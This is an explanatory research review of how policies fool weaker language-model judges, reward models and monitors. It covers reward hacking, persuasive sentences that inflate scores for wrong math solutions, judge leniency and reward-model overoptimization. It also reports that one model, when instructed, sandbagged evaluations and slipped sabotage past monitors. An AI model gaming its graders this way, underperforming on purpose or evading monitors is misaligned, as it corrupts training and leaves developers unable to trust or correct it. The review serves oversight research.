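# Stronger models fooling weaker monitors, judges and reward models

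## What does it mean for a stronger model to fool a weaker supervisor?

Developers of large language models use other language models to check much of what those models produce. The checking model may grade answers during training, choose between two drafts, or read the log of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to look for misconduct. People cannot check as many outputs as training requires, and many tasks, such as summarising a long file or doing open-ended research, have no answer key. But the checking model makes mistakes, and it is often smaller or older than the model it checks. When it misses a wrong or harmful output, that output is treated as good. AI safety researchers study this problem because it already distorts training and they expect future systems to become more capable than the people and models available to check them.

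### Judges, reward models and monitors

The model being supervised is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training updates the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

A *judge* is a language model prompted in ordinary language to say whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. An off-the-shelf model can do this without further training. Its verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of website grading, runs every comparison twice with the order swapped. Training a model with a judge's verdicts as the reward is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

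A *reward model*, by contrast, is trained specifically to score answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers labeled to show which one was preferred, and it outputs a number for each answer. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. With enough data from the right domain, a reward model can be more accurate than a prompted judge and cheaper to run. Some reward models produce written verdicts, which makes them harder to distinguish from prompted judges.

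A *monitor* reads an agent's actions, or the written reasoning that precedes them (its chain of thought), and flags suspected misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. It treats monitorability as dependent on both models, since some agents' reasoning is harder to follow. A judge makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer, whereas a monitor makes one when it flags a harmless action. The dangerous error for a monitor is a false negative, where it fails to flag misbehavior.

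Here, "supervisor" means a monitor, judge or reward model. A supervisor's score is a *proxy* for what the developers want. To find out how good the proxy is, researchers need a better reference score, called the *gold* score. In mathematics, an answer key can provide it. Elsewhere, researchers often use a stronger model's score, which is only as good as that model. For example, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies with judges of 3 or 20 billion parameters, then grades the results with a 120-billion-parameter model that isn't used in training.

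*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score by exploiting its errors while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a stricter definition that requires true quality to fall. The survey describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as training the policy toward one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

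### Why the supervisor is often the weaker model

The most obvious reason to use a weaker supervisor is price. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that using Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, to find the first wrong step in recorded tasks cost $10.70 to $27.20 per thousand tasks, with a median wait of 7 to 10 seconds per task. A specialised scorer did comparable work for 6 to 73 cents per thousand, in about a third of a second or less. At those rates, a million judgments would cost more than $10,000 with Sonnet 5 and less than $1,000 with the scorer. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OSReward* that the few judges of computer-use agents accurate enough to trust cost too much for the millions of verdicts that training and evaluation require.

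Speed also matters, because training can't continue until the scores arrive. In *SeekJudge* (2026), which also concerns computer-use agents, overhead was 18.3 seconds per round of interaction, most of it spent waiting for the reward model. Judging while the agent was still working cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds.

A supervisor that uses less compute is not necessarily worse. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and used it to reward a policy answering science questions. The policy's score on the grading rubric rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached only 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

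The remaining reason for using a weaker supervisor is trust, and a larger budget does not remove it. A developer who suspects a new model of concealing something gains little by asking a copy of that model to check. OpenAI accordingly describes "trusted but weaker monitors" overseeing stronger agents as the goal, although its tests found that larger and more capable models generally monitor better. An older model is easier to trust but less capable. The newest model also has no stronger successor to grade it. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to train each generation with the previous one as judge, and they design their experiments to imitate that.

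### Error, selection and deception

A supervisor can approve a bad output for quite different reasons, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A supervisor may simply be wrong about an ordinary output. Researchers can measure this by collecting outputs from a model that hasn't been trained against the supervisor, labelling them carefully, and counting the supervisor's mistakes. Sun and colleagues did this for 27 judges, using 1,019 recorded runs of computer-use agents labelled by human annotators. The judges had to answer a yes-or-no question, and on 284 especially hard runs the best judge scored below 70% and the average judge scored 52%. The judges far more often accepted failed runs in which the agent announced success than rejected successful runs.

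Training can then select for answers that the supervisor misjudges. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to one question and all eight are wrong. If the judge rates one of them higher than the rest, the update makes similar answers more likely, and over many updates the policy drifts toward errors that the judge doesn't catch. This can happen without the policy representing the judge or aiming to mislead it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a small policy that was learning grade-school arithmetic under a judge with 7 billion parameters. The policy correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer, which reads like any other solution and contains no trick phrase.

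Evidence of selection has to come from training runs and show a change. If a judge accepts a third of wrong answers both before and after training, it has erred throughout, but the policy has not learned to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore records exploitation only when wrong-but-accepted outputs of a given type rise at least five percentage points above their share before training, at two evaluations in a row. A control run also helps show whether the judge's reward is what keeps a policy from improving. When Wang repeated the training with an answer key in place of the judge, the larger of two policies gained about five percentage points in accuracy, which it had not done under any of the judges. Its earlier failure to improve therefore came from the judge's reward, not from the rest of the training recipe. The smaller policy gained nothing detectable either way.

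Deliberate deception is a stronger claim, that the model acted in order to get something past its supervisor. A wrong answer that got through is not enough to establish this. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against inferring a mechanism from its symptoms in this way in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. The relevant evidence comes from tests that vary what a model is told about being observed, or that instruct it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT‑6 Astra reports results of the second kind. When pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these findings rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They therefore show that Astra can do so, but give little evidence about whether it is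 inclined to. In OpenAI's broader evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

Good results under ordinary conditions don't show whether a model could deceive its supervisor. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found that several leading models reason legibly by default, but they present their measure as a complement to stress tests against deliberately evasive models.

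The categories overlap. Training a policy against a fixed judge changes the policy's answers but not the judge, so selection favors answers that benefit from the judge's existing errors. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports recent evidence that policies that learn harmless-looking shortcuts may later conceal their intentions. If that evidence holds up, selection can lead to deception.

### A worked example

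If a policy answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones will accept 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones. About 13% of those 62 answers are wrong.

Now suppose that training changes only the policy's wrong answers, until the judge accepts 80% of them. The judge still accepts 54 right answers, but it now accepts 32 wrong ones, so 37% of the answers it accepts are wrong. The policy is as accurate as before, but acceptance has risen from 62% to 86%, which would look like progress to anyone who watched only the proxy.

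In general, if *a* is the policy's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

wrong share of accepted answers = (1 − *a*)*f* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

In this formula, a more accurate policy can offset a supervisor that accepts more of the wrong answers it sees. With *f* at 80%, a policy that was right 86% of the time would leave the same share of errors among accepted answers as at the start. A stronger policy's errors could therefore be far more convincing without making up more of the accepted answers, because it makes fewer errors. Studies that report *f* and studies that report the share of accepted answers that are wrong can therefore disagree about whether things got worse.

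The invented figures are close to a real case. One of Wang's runs trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against a judge with 3 billion. Over 150 steps, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems fell from 61% to 59%, while the share of its answers to them that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%. By the end, the judge accepted 90 answers in every 100 but only 59 were right, so at least 31 of the 90 accepted answers (34%) were wrong. Before training, at least 8 of every 69 accepted answers (12%) were wrong.

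### What "stronger" means

In that run, the policy was the "weaker" party by size. The *capability gap* is the supervised model's ability minus the supervisor's, and it means little unless the measure of ability is specified. Parameter counts are easy to obtain, but accuracy on the task is closer to what matters. General ratings such as Elo summarize many contests in one number per player, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins.

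These measures can rank the same two models differently. Kenton and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and the smaller, less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Yet the judge could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems, slightly more than the policy could at first, though the policy overtook it after a little training. One of Wang's judges had only 0.39 times the policy's parameters but solved nearly as many of the held-out problems, 58.5% against the policy's 61%.

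A more expensive model is not always a more reliable judge. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had two judges attempt the tasks they would grade. On a task about intervals, the expensive frontier model succeeded in one of three attempts, while the cheaper model succeeded in all three. When judging, the frontier model had praised a bug that also appeared in its own solutions, and the cheaper model had not. Three attempts is a very small sample, but the paper sensibly concludes that reliability depends on the combination of judge and task, not on the model's tier.

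Recognising a correct solution is also a separate skill from solving the problem, and how well a model does it depends on how one extracts its verdict. Xie and colleagues scored a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts and at 0.835 when a classifier read them from its activations (1 would be perfect agreement with the reference labels). An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts scored 0.609. On that evidence, comparing parameter counts could misidentify which model is more capable.

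### Two accounts of exploitability

On one account, how easily a judge can be fooled depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy it supervises. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this view, a judge that works today will fail as policies improve unless developers improve the judge too, and even a poor judge is safe to use with a weaker policy. The rival account holds that it depends on the judge's own ability. A good judge would then be hard to fool even for a stronger policy, while a policy no better than the judge could fool a bad one.

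Much of the obvious evidence fits both accounts. Kenton and colleagues found that the hacking started sooner with a weaker judge, but using a weaker judge both lowers the judge's ability and widens the gap. Wang points out that separating the accounts requires an experiment with pairs of models that have similar gaps but judges of different ability.

A test also needs to hold the amount of training constant. In Wang's runs with the 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy, it took 30 to 45 steps for the judge to accept half of the wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start. A test that ended at step 10 would have made this judge look much safer than one that ended at step 150, even though the judge and the initial gap were the same.

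## How easily do persuasive wrong answers sway a language-model judge?

A judge can be wrong about answers from models that never trained against it. These errors exist before training starts, and persuasive wording can add to them.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much persuasive sentences raised the scores that language-model judges gave to incorrect mathematical solutions. The study used up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, from elementary arithmetic to college mathematics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a solution to each question with deliberate errors in the arithmetic, the reasoning or the notation. Fourteen judges, from open models with a billion parameters to GPT-4o, then scored every solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence.

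The sentences came in seven kinds, none of which changed the mathematics. Some claimed that the judge had approved similar work before ("consistency"), that most people agreed ("majority") or that an expert had checked the solution ("authority"). Others flattered the judge, asked for pity, asked it to repay the writer's effort ("reciprocity"), or suggested that a logical model would naturally approve ("identity").

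The effect was usually small, although the abstract reports increases of up to 8%. For the four judges that the paper covers in most detail, the reciprocity sentence raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The consistency sentence raised it in 22, the majority sentence in 11 and the pity sentence in 7. Where scores rose, the average increase ranged from 0.9% for pity to 3.6% for consistency.

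Even those averages overstate how much persuasion helps, because they leave out every case in which the score fell. GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six benchmarks when a solution claimed majority support, by as much as 6.5%. Averaging its published results over all 42 combinations of sentence and benchmark gives a fall of about 0.7%, so adding a sentence picked at random would, on average, have slightly lowered the score from this judge.

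The scores that judges gave before any persuasion are more worrying, because GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly marked down ordinary errors. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, it gave the wrong solutions an average of 4.20 out of 5, while GPT-4o gave the same solutions 2.92. Adding the consistency sentence raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average to 4.38, so changing the judge made about seven times as much difference as adding the sentence. The grading instructions also asked for clarity and completeness, so a wrong solution could fairly earn some marks, but both judges worked from the same instructions.

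Two sentences together raised scores more than one did. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, the consistency sentence raised scores by an average of 2.4% alone and 7.8% when combined with the identity sentence.

Hwang and colleagues also had this judge compare two solutions, A and B, to each of 100 MATH problems, in both orders. Without persuasion, it preferred A 36% of the time and B 41%, and called the rest ties. With the consistency sentence added to A, it preferred A 42% of the time and B 40.5%. Ties fell from 23% to 17.5%, accounting for nearly all of A's gain, so the sentence seems to have affected close calls more than clear ones. A also gained with four of the five other sentences that have published results, and lost slightly with the pity sentence. A six-point shift on 100 problems is weak evidence about any single sentence, though the direction was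 fairly consistent.

Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of sentences appealing to consistency or pity, but not of those appealing to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make it easier to sway, apparently because it worked the persuasive claims into its own justification. Hwang and colleagues tested both remedies on one judge and one benchmark, so a stronger judge that reasons at length might respond differently.

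### Do larger judges resist better?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that a judge model's size gives it little protection. Their Qwen 2.5 results support this conclusion for one kind of sentence but contradict it for another. The table averages their published figures over the six benchmarks.

| Judge size (parameters) | Score for wrong solutions, no persuasion | Change with authority sentence | Change with consistency sentence |
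|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.70 | +8.6% | +3.7% |
| 3 billion | 3.65 | +5.4% | +8.5% |
| 7 billion | 3.43 | +3.4% | +7.9% |
| 14 billion | 3.51 | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| 72 billion | 3.38 | +0.9% | +4.0% |

Claiming that an expert had checked the work swayed larger judges much less than smaller ones, but appealing to the judge's past decisions worked better on the largest model than on the smallest. Whether a larger judge is harder to sway may depend on the phrase, since different phrases exploit different weaknesses.

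Other comparisons in the paper are harder to interpret. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, raised its scores in more cases than the 8-billion-parameter version did. Hwang and colleagues also call GPT-4o more susceptible than the smaller GPT-4o mini, but persuasion succeeded in 14 of 42 cases with GPT-4o and in 11 or 12 with GPT-4o mini. They suggest that stronger models may understand persuasive language better and so respond to it more, which is possible, but a difference of two or three cases can't establish it. The authority sentence raised one tiny Llama judge's score from 3.07 to 4.69 on the AMC benchmark, which has only 40 questions. The judge's scores on the other five benchmarks rose by 2.6% to 5.2%.

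A judge's size is also a weak guide to its performance when nobody is trying to persuade it. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 judges on eight benchmarks and found that a 4-billion-parameter judge came within 1.7 percentage points of the best 14-billion-parameter one. The subject mattered far more. The top judges scored 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

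### Accepting too readily

A judge that rarely rejects anything will pass wrong answers whether or not they are persuasive. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Consensus*, a study largely from the National University of Singapore. They had 14 models each write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found 453 of the 5,973 items invalid.

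Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they also typically accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

Overall accuracy barely reflects this. Only about 7.5% of the feedback items were invalid, so a judge with those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approved everything without reading it (92.5%). At this mix, about 6% of the items the first judge accepted would be invalid, but if half of all items were invalid, that share would rise to 44%.

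Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was the strictest judge. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share among the 14 judges. Some of the difference between judges therefore comes from how readily they reject feedback, rather than how well they tell good from bad. Some models with high general ability, as measured by Elo ratings from human preference votes, were poor at spotting invalid feedback.

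Combining the judges' votes helped modestly. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid items, and a rule that rejected an item when at least four judges objected caught 30.9%. All 14 judges missed the same quarter or so of the invalid items, so no voting rule could have caught those.

Judges are also too lenient outside programming feedback. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 judges mark answers as correct or incorrect on 21 tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, every judge marked more answers correct than actually were, by 11 to 22 percentage points. On creative writing, where the labels came from human preferences, the excess was 23 to 36 points.

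### Solving a question and judging an answer to it

One might expect a judge to catch mistakes on questions it can answer itself. If so, developers could pick judges by their test scores, and a judge would become unreliable roughly where its knowledge ran out.

The results of Lin and colleagues appear to support this. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 was 91% on the MMLU-Pro questions it could answer and 35% on those it got wrong.

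But F1 depends heavily on the share of answers that are right. A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 95% if 90% of the answers are right, and 33% if 20% are right. The answering model can often solve the same questions as the judge, so much of the gap between 91% and 35% could arise even if the judge's knowledge made no difference to its verdicts.

To deal with this, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts about each question: whether the judge solved it (*G*), whether the judge's verdict was correct (*J*) and whether the answer under review was right (*A*). They then computed the partial correlation between solving and judging, which removes the linear influence of *A*:

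*r*(*GJ*|*A*) = [*r*(*GJ*) − *r*(*GA*) × *r*(*JA*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*GA*)²)(1 − *r*(*JA*)²)]

Here *r*(*GJ*) is the ordinary correlation between solving and judging, and the other pairs use the same notation. A value of 0 means no linear link remains. For 11 judges on three of the datasets, 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5.

This is good evidence against choosing a judge by its test scores alone. It is weaker evidence that being able to solve a question doesn't help a judge catch errors, because the calculation pools right and wrong answers. Judges accept nearly all right answers anyway, so including them could dilute a real benefit on wrong ones. Cases where the judge had solved the question and the answering model had not are more informative. On these cases in MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60%, while two of the Gemini Flash models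 did well. This suggests that at least some judges often miss errors on questions they can solve.

Lin and colleagues then put the judge's own answer into its instructions as a reference. The partial correlation rose by 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. Some of this increase follows from the design, since a judge that compares answers with its own will tend to be right when its own answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. A weaker judge would reject correct answers that it couldn't reach itself, which makes the method awkward for supervising a stronger model.

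### Filling in missing steps

Being able to predict where an argument should go can also cause a mistake. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models for proofs in logic problems made of numbered rules and facts. One problem included a rule that two conditions, labeled "operational" and "dispensers", together imply a third, "controlled". QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, cited the two conditions and concluded "controlled" without citing the rule.

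Without the rule, the step doesn't follow, so Prover9, a program that checks formal proofs, rejected it. The language-model judges accepted it, and Wu and colleagues think the judges supplied the missing rule themselves because the step looked plausible.

In this example the rule was in the problem statement, so the conclusion was true and only the proof was defective. The same habit would do more harm if the missing premise were false, because a judge might then accept a wrong conclusion whose argument resembles a sound one. Wu and colleagues give only one example of this error and don't report how often it occurs. But judges have many chances to make it, since citing too few premises was among the most frequent faults in the proofs they collected.

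Judges also reject valid proofs, which leniency alone doesn't explain. Another proof reasoned that one of two things must be true and that each ruled out infection, so infection was ruled out. The logic is sound, but it combines several operations in one step, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open model, marked it invalid.

When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged whole proofs, it agreed with human experts on the validity of 71.5% of them. The version of the model that reasons at length agreed on 83.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro on 83.9%. All three had reference proofs to consult. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp only translated each step into formal notation and Prover9 checked the steps, agreement rose to 95.2% without a reference proof. This suggests that the model could read the proofs well enough but was much less reliable at deciding whether one line followed from another.

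### How questions, answers and judges combine

An error rate measured on one set of answers may not carry over to another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested whether 16 judges reversed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Most did so more often on a harder benchmark, three of them at least 2.4 times as often, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often. Comparing the judges only on easy questions would have understated the differences between them.

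Language-model judges can differ greatly in how well they detect flaws. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations in which one contained a single planted flaw. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the faulty turn and name the type of flaw. The judges' ratings spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that makes the best judge's odds of getting a given pair right about a thousand times the worst judge's. The weaker judges tended to put flaws of every type into the same category, which suggests that they did not understand what was wrong. Rewriting the instructions for a mid-ranked judge did not close the gap.

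Weak judges can still produce sensible rankings. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, found that less capable judges gave higher scores, while capable judges kept the broad order of the models and disagreed mostly about those in the middle. *MLIRBench* (2026) gave 900 stored answers about compiler code to two OpenAI judges. GPT-4.1 scored the nine answering models between 1.2 and 6.7 points higher than the newer GPT-5.4 Mini did, yet the top three stayed in the same order. The size of the gap varied with the model that wrote the answers.

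On some tests, the choice of judge hardly matters. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on 99.6% of more than 437,000 stored answers. At least some of those tests call for a letter or a true-or-false answer, which leaves little room for persuasion or for a missing step. Two strong judges can also agree on a wrong verdict.

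### What this implies about the capability gap

Little of this evidence tests whether a wider capability gap between model and judge makes the judge easier to fool. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote every wrong solution and the persuasive sentences came from fixed templates. The gap changed only when the judge did, so the results can't separate the two accounts of exploitability. Lin and colleagues chose judges stronger than the models they judged, which is the reverse of the case that worries safety researchers.

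Jain and colleagues used many answering models, but they pooled all the labeled feedback when computing each judge's error rates. Their statistical correction also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the feedback. When calibrated on five of the six labeled models, it estimated the sixth model's accuracy to within about 1.2 percentage points, so the assumption can't have been badly wrong there. But five of the six had accuracies between 92.8% and 95.4%, which is a narrow range for testing the effect of a stronger writer. The most accurate, Claude 3 Opus, produced only 40 invalid items, too few to estimate precisely how often a judge accepts its mistakes.

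Two studies come closer to answering this, though neither isolates how often a judge accepts a wrong answer. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) paired three answering models with several judges on difficult mathematics problems that allowed up to 20 turns of questions. Gemini 3 Flash solved between 59.6% and 69.2% of the problems depending on the judge, and it outperformed the other two models with every judge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used the strongest models from one half-year to compare answers from the next half-year's models. Replacing the strongest judge with the second or third strongest made little difference to how well the method predicted the newer models' performance. A slightly outdated judge can therefore still be useful, although all three judges were among the best of their time.

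Varying only the strength of the answering model would not show whether stronger models are more persuasive, because they make their mistakes on harder questions. Suppose that a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whoever wrote them. A weak model makes 40 mistakes, 30 on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, and the judge accepts 12 of them, or 30%. A strong model makes 10 mistakes, all on hard questions, and the judge accepts 6 of them, or 60%. The strong model appears twice as good at fooling the judge, although its wrong answers are no more convincing than the weak model's answers to equally hard questions. A fair test would have both models argue for wrong answers to the same questions.

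## What happens when a policy is optimized against a fixed reward model?

Optimizing a policy against a reward model favors both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. At first, true quality usually rises with the score, since a usable reward model is right more often than wrong. With enough optimization, quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization.

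Researchers had often noticed this effect but had not measured it carefully until Gao, Schulman and Hilton did so at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Later studies still use their experimental design and curves.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human graders with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score as the gold score. They built 100,000 comparisons by sampling pairs of answers and marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they never gave to the policy. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on answers written by people.

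One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? From ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single question vary erratically, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also rated the pothole answer above the correct answer, the sponge, so it is an imperfect substitute for a person.

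The design therefore leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum summary of the paper, first author leogao suggests that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

### How far a policy has moved

To plot quality against optimization, one needs a measure of how much optimization has taken place. Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the starting policy π₀ and the optimized policy π:

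KL = the average, over answers *y* that π produces, of log[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Two identical policies have a KL of 0. If every answer the new policy gives is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the old policy, the KL is 1 nat.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The policy's weights don't change, but the policy and the picker together act like a new policy, and one can calculate its KL exactly. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let *u* be the chance that a given answer beats a random one. For a random answer, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its density is *n* × *u*^(*n*−1), because the other *n* − 1 answers must all rank lower. The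 best-of-*n* policy therefore makes an answer at rank *u* more likely by that same factor. The average of log *u* for the best of *n* is −1/*n*, which gives

KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Ten samples come to 1.4 nats and a thousand to 5.9, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and each step starts from where the last one ended. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also requires far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy, such as a harmless shift in wording, add KL without affecting either score. KL is therefore a reasonable measure of optimization within one method but a poor way to compare methods.

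### Two curves with a peak

Gao and colleagues set *d* = √KL and found that simple formulas described the average gold score *R*, measured relative to the starting policy:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines how strongly overoptimization then lowers the score. Their values differ between methods, so a fit for best-of-*n* can't be reused for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas to fit the data and did not derive them from theory. But they settled on the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training.

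The peak of the best-of-*n* curve follows from setting its slope to zero. The slope of α*d* − β*d*² is α − 2β*d*, which is zero at *d* = α/2β. The gold score there is α²/4β. It returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β, twice as far out. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| *d* | KL (nats) | Samples needed | Gold score gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
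| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Sampling six answers per question captures three-quarters of the available gain. A developer who never samples more than a hundred would not see the decline, and losing the whole gain would take millions of samples. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, because further training steps keep moving the policy.

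For reinforcement learning, the same calculation shows that the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β*d*. Because the ratio α/β is in the exponent, a small change in β can move the peak a long way. If the ratio rises from 4 to 5, the value of *d* at the peak is multiplied by about 2.7 and the KL by about 7.4.

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before the gold score peaked, and the peak was higher. In the best-of-*n* runs, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, and nearly all the improvement came from a lower β. If the trend is logarithmic, though, each tenfold increase in size reduces β by only about the same amount as the last.

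Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training early. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model along the way looks more promising on paper. Suppose that a developer divides a distance *d* into *k* equal stages and uses a fresh reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

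*k* × (*d*/*k*) × [α − β log(*d*/*k*)] = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*),

which is β*d* log *k* more than a single reward model would give. This is a prediction from the fitted formula and not an experimental result. It must also fail when *k* is large, because the stages become so short that the formula no longer applies.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. Some high-scoring answers are then good and others are lucky. If both quantities are normally distributed, the share of a proxy gain that is real is, on average,

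Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

If the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and have equal variance, answers that score two points above average on the proxy score one point above average on gold, on average. Only half the proxy gain is real, but further optimization still raises the gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length even where extra length no longer helps. In other experiments with the same kind of model, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. They interpret β as mostly reflecting this kind of failure, and its decrease with reward-model size as meaning that larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar answers. The two effects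 may not be fully separable. When a reader of the forum post raised that objection, leogao agreed that only part of the noise effect could be cleanly isolated.

Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

### Larger policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly equal. If exploitability depended on the capability gap, we would expect the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. It didn't reach the peak in fewer steps either, since its KL was lower than the smaller policy's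 after the same number of steps.

Both policies were at least a hundred times the size of that reward model, so the gap might already have been too wide for a further increase to matter. But the amount of overoptimization also hardly changed with policy size when the reward model had 3 billion parameters, which made it larger than one policy and smaller than the other. Changing the reward model's size, by contrast, changed the curves substantially. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whatever mix of size and data had produced that error. These results favor the explanation that the supervisor's own ability matters most.

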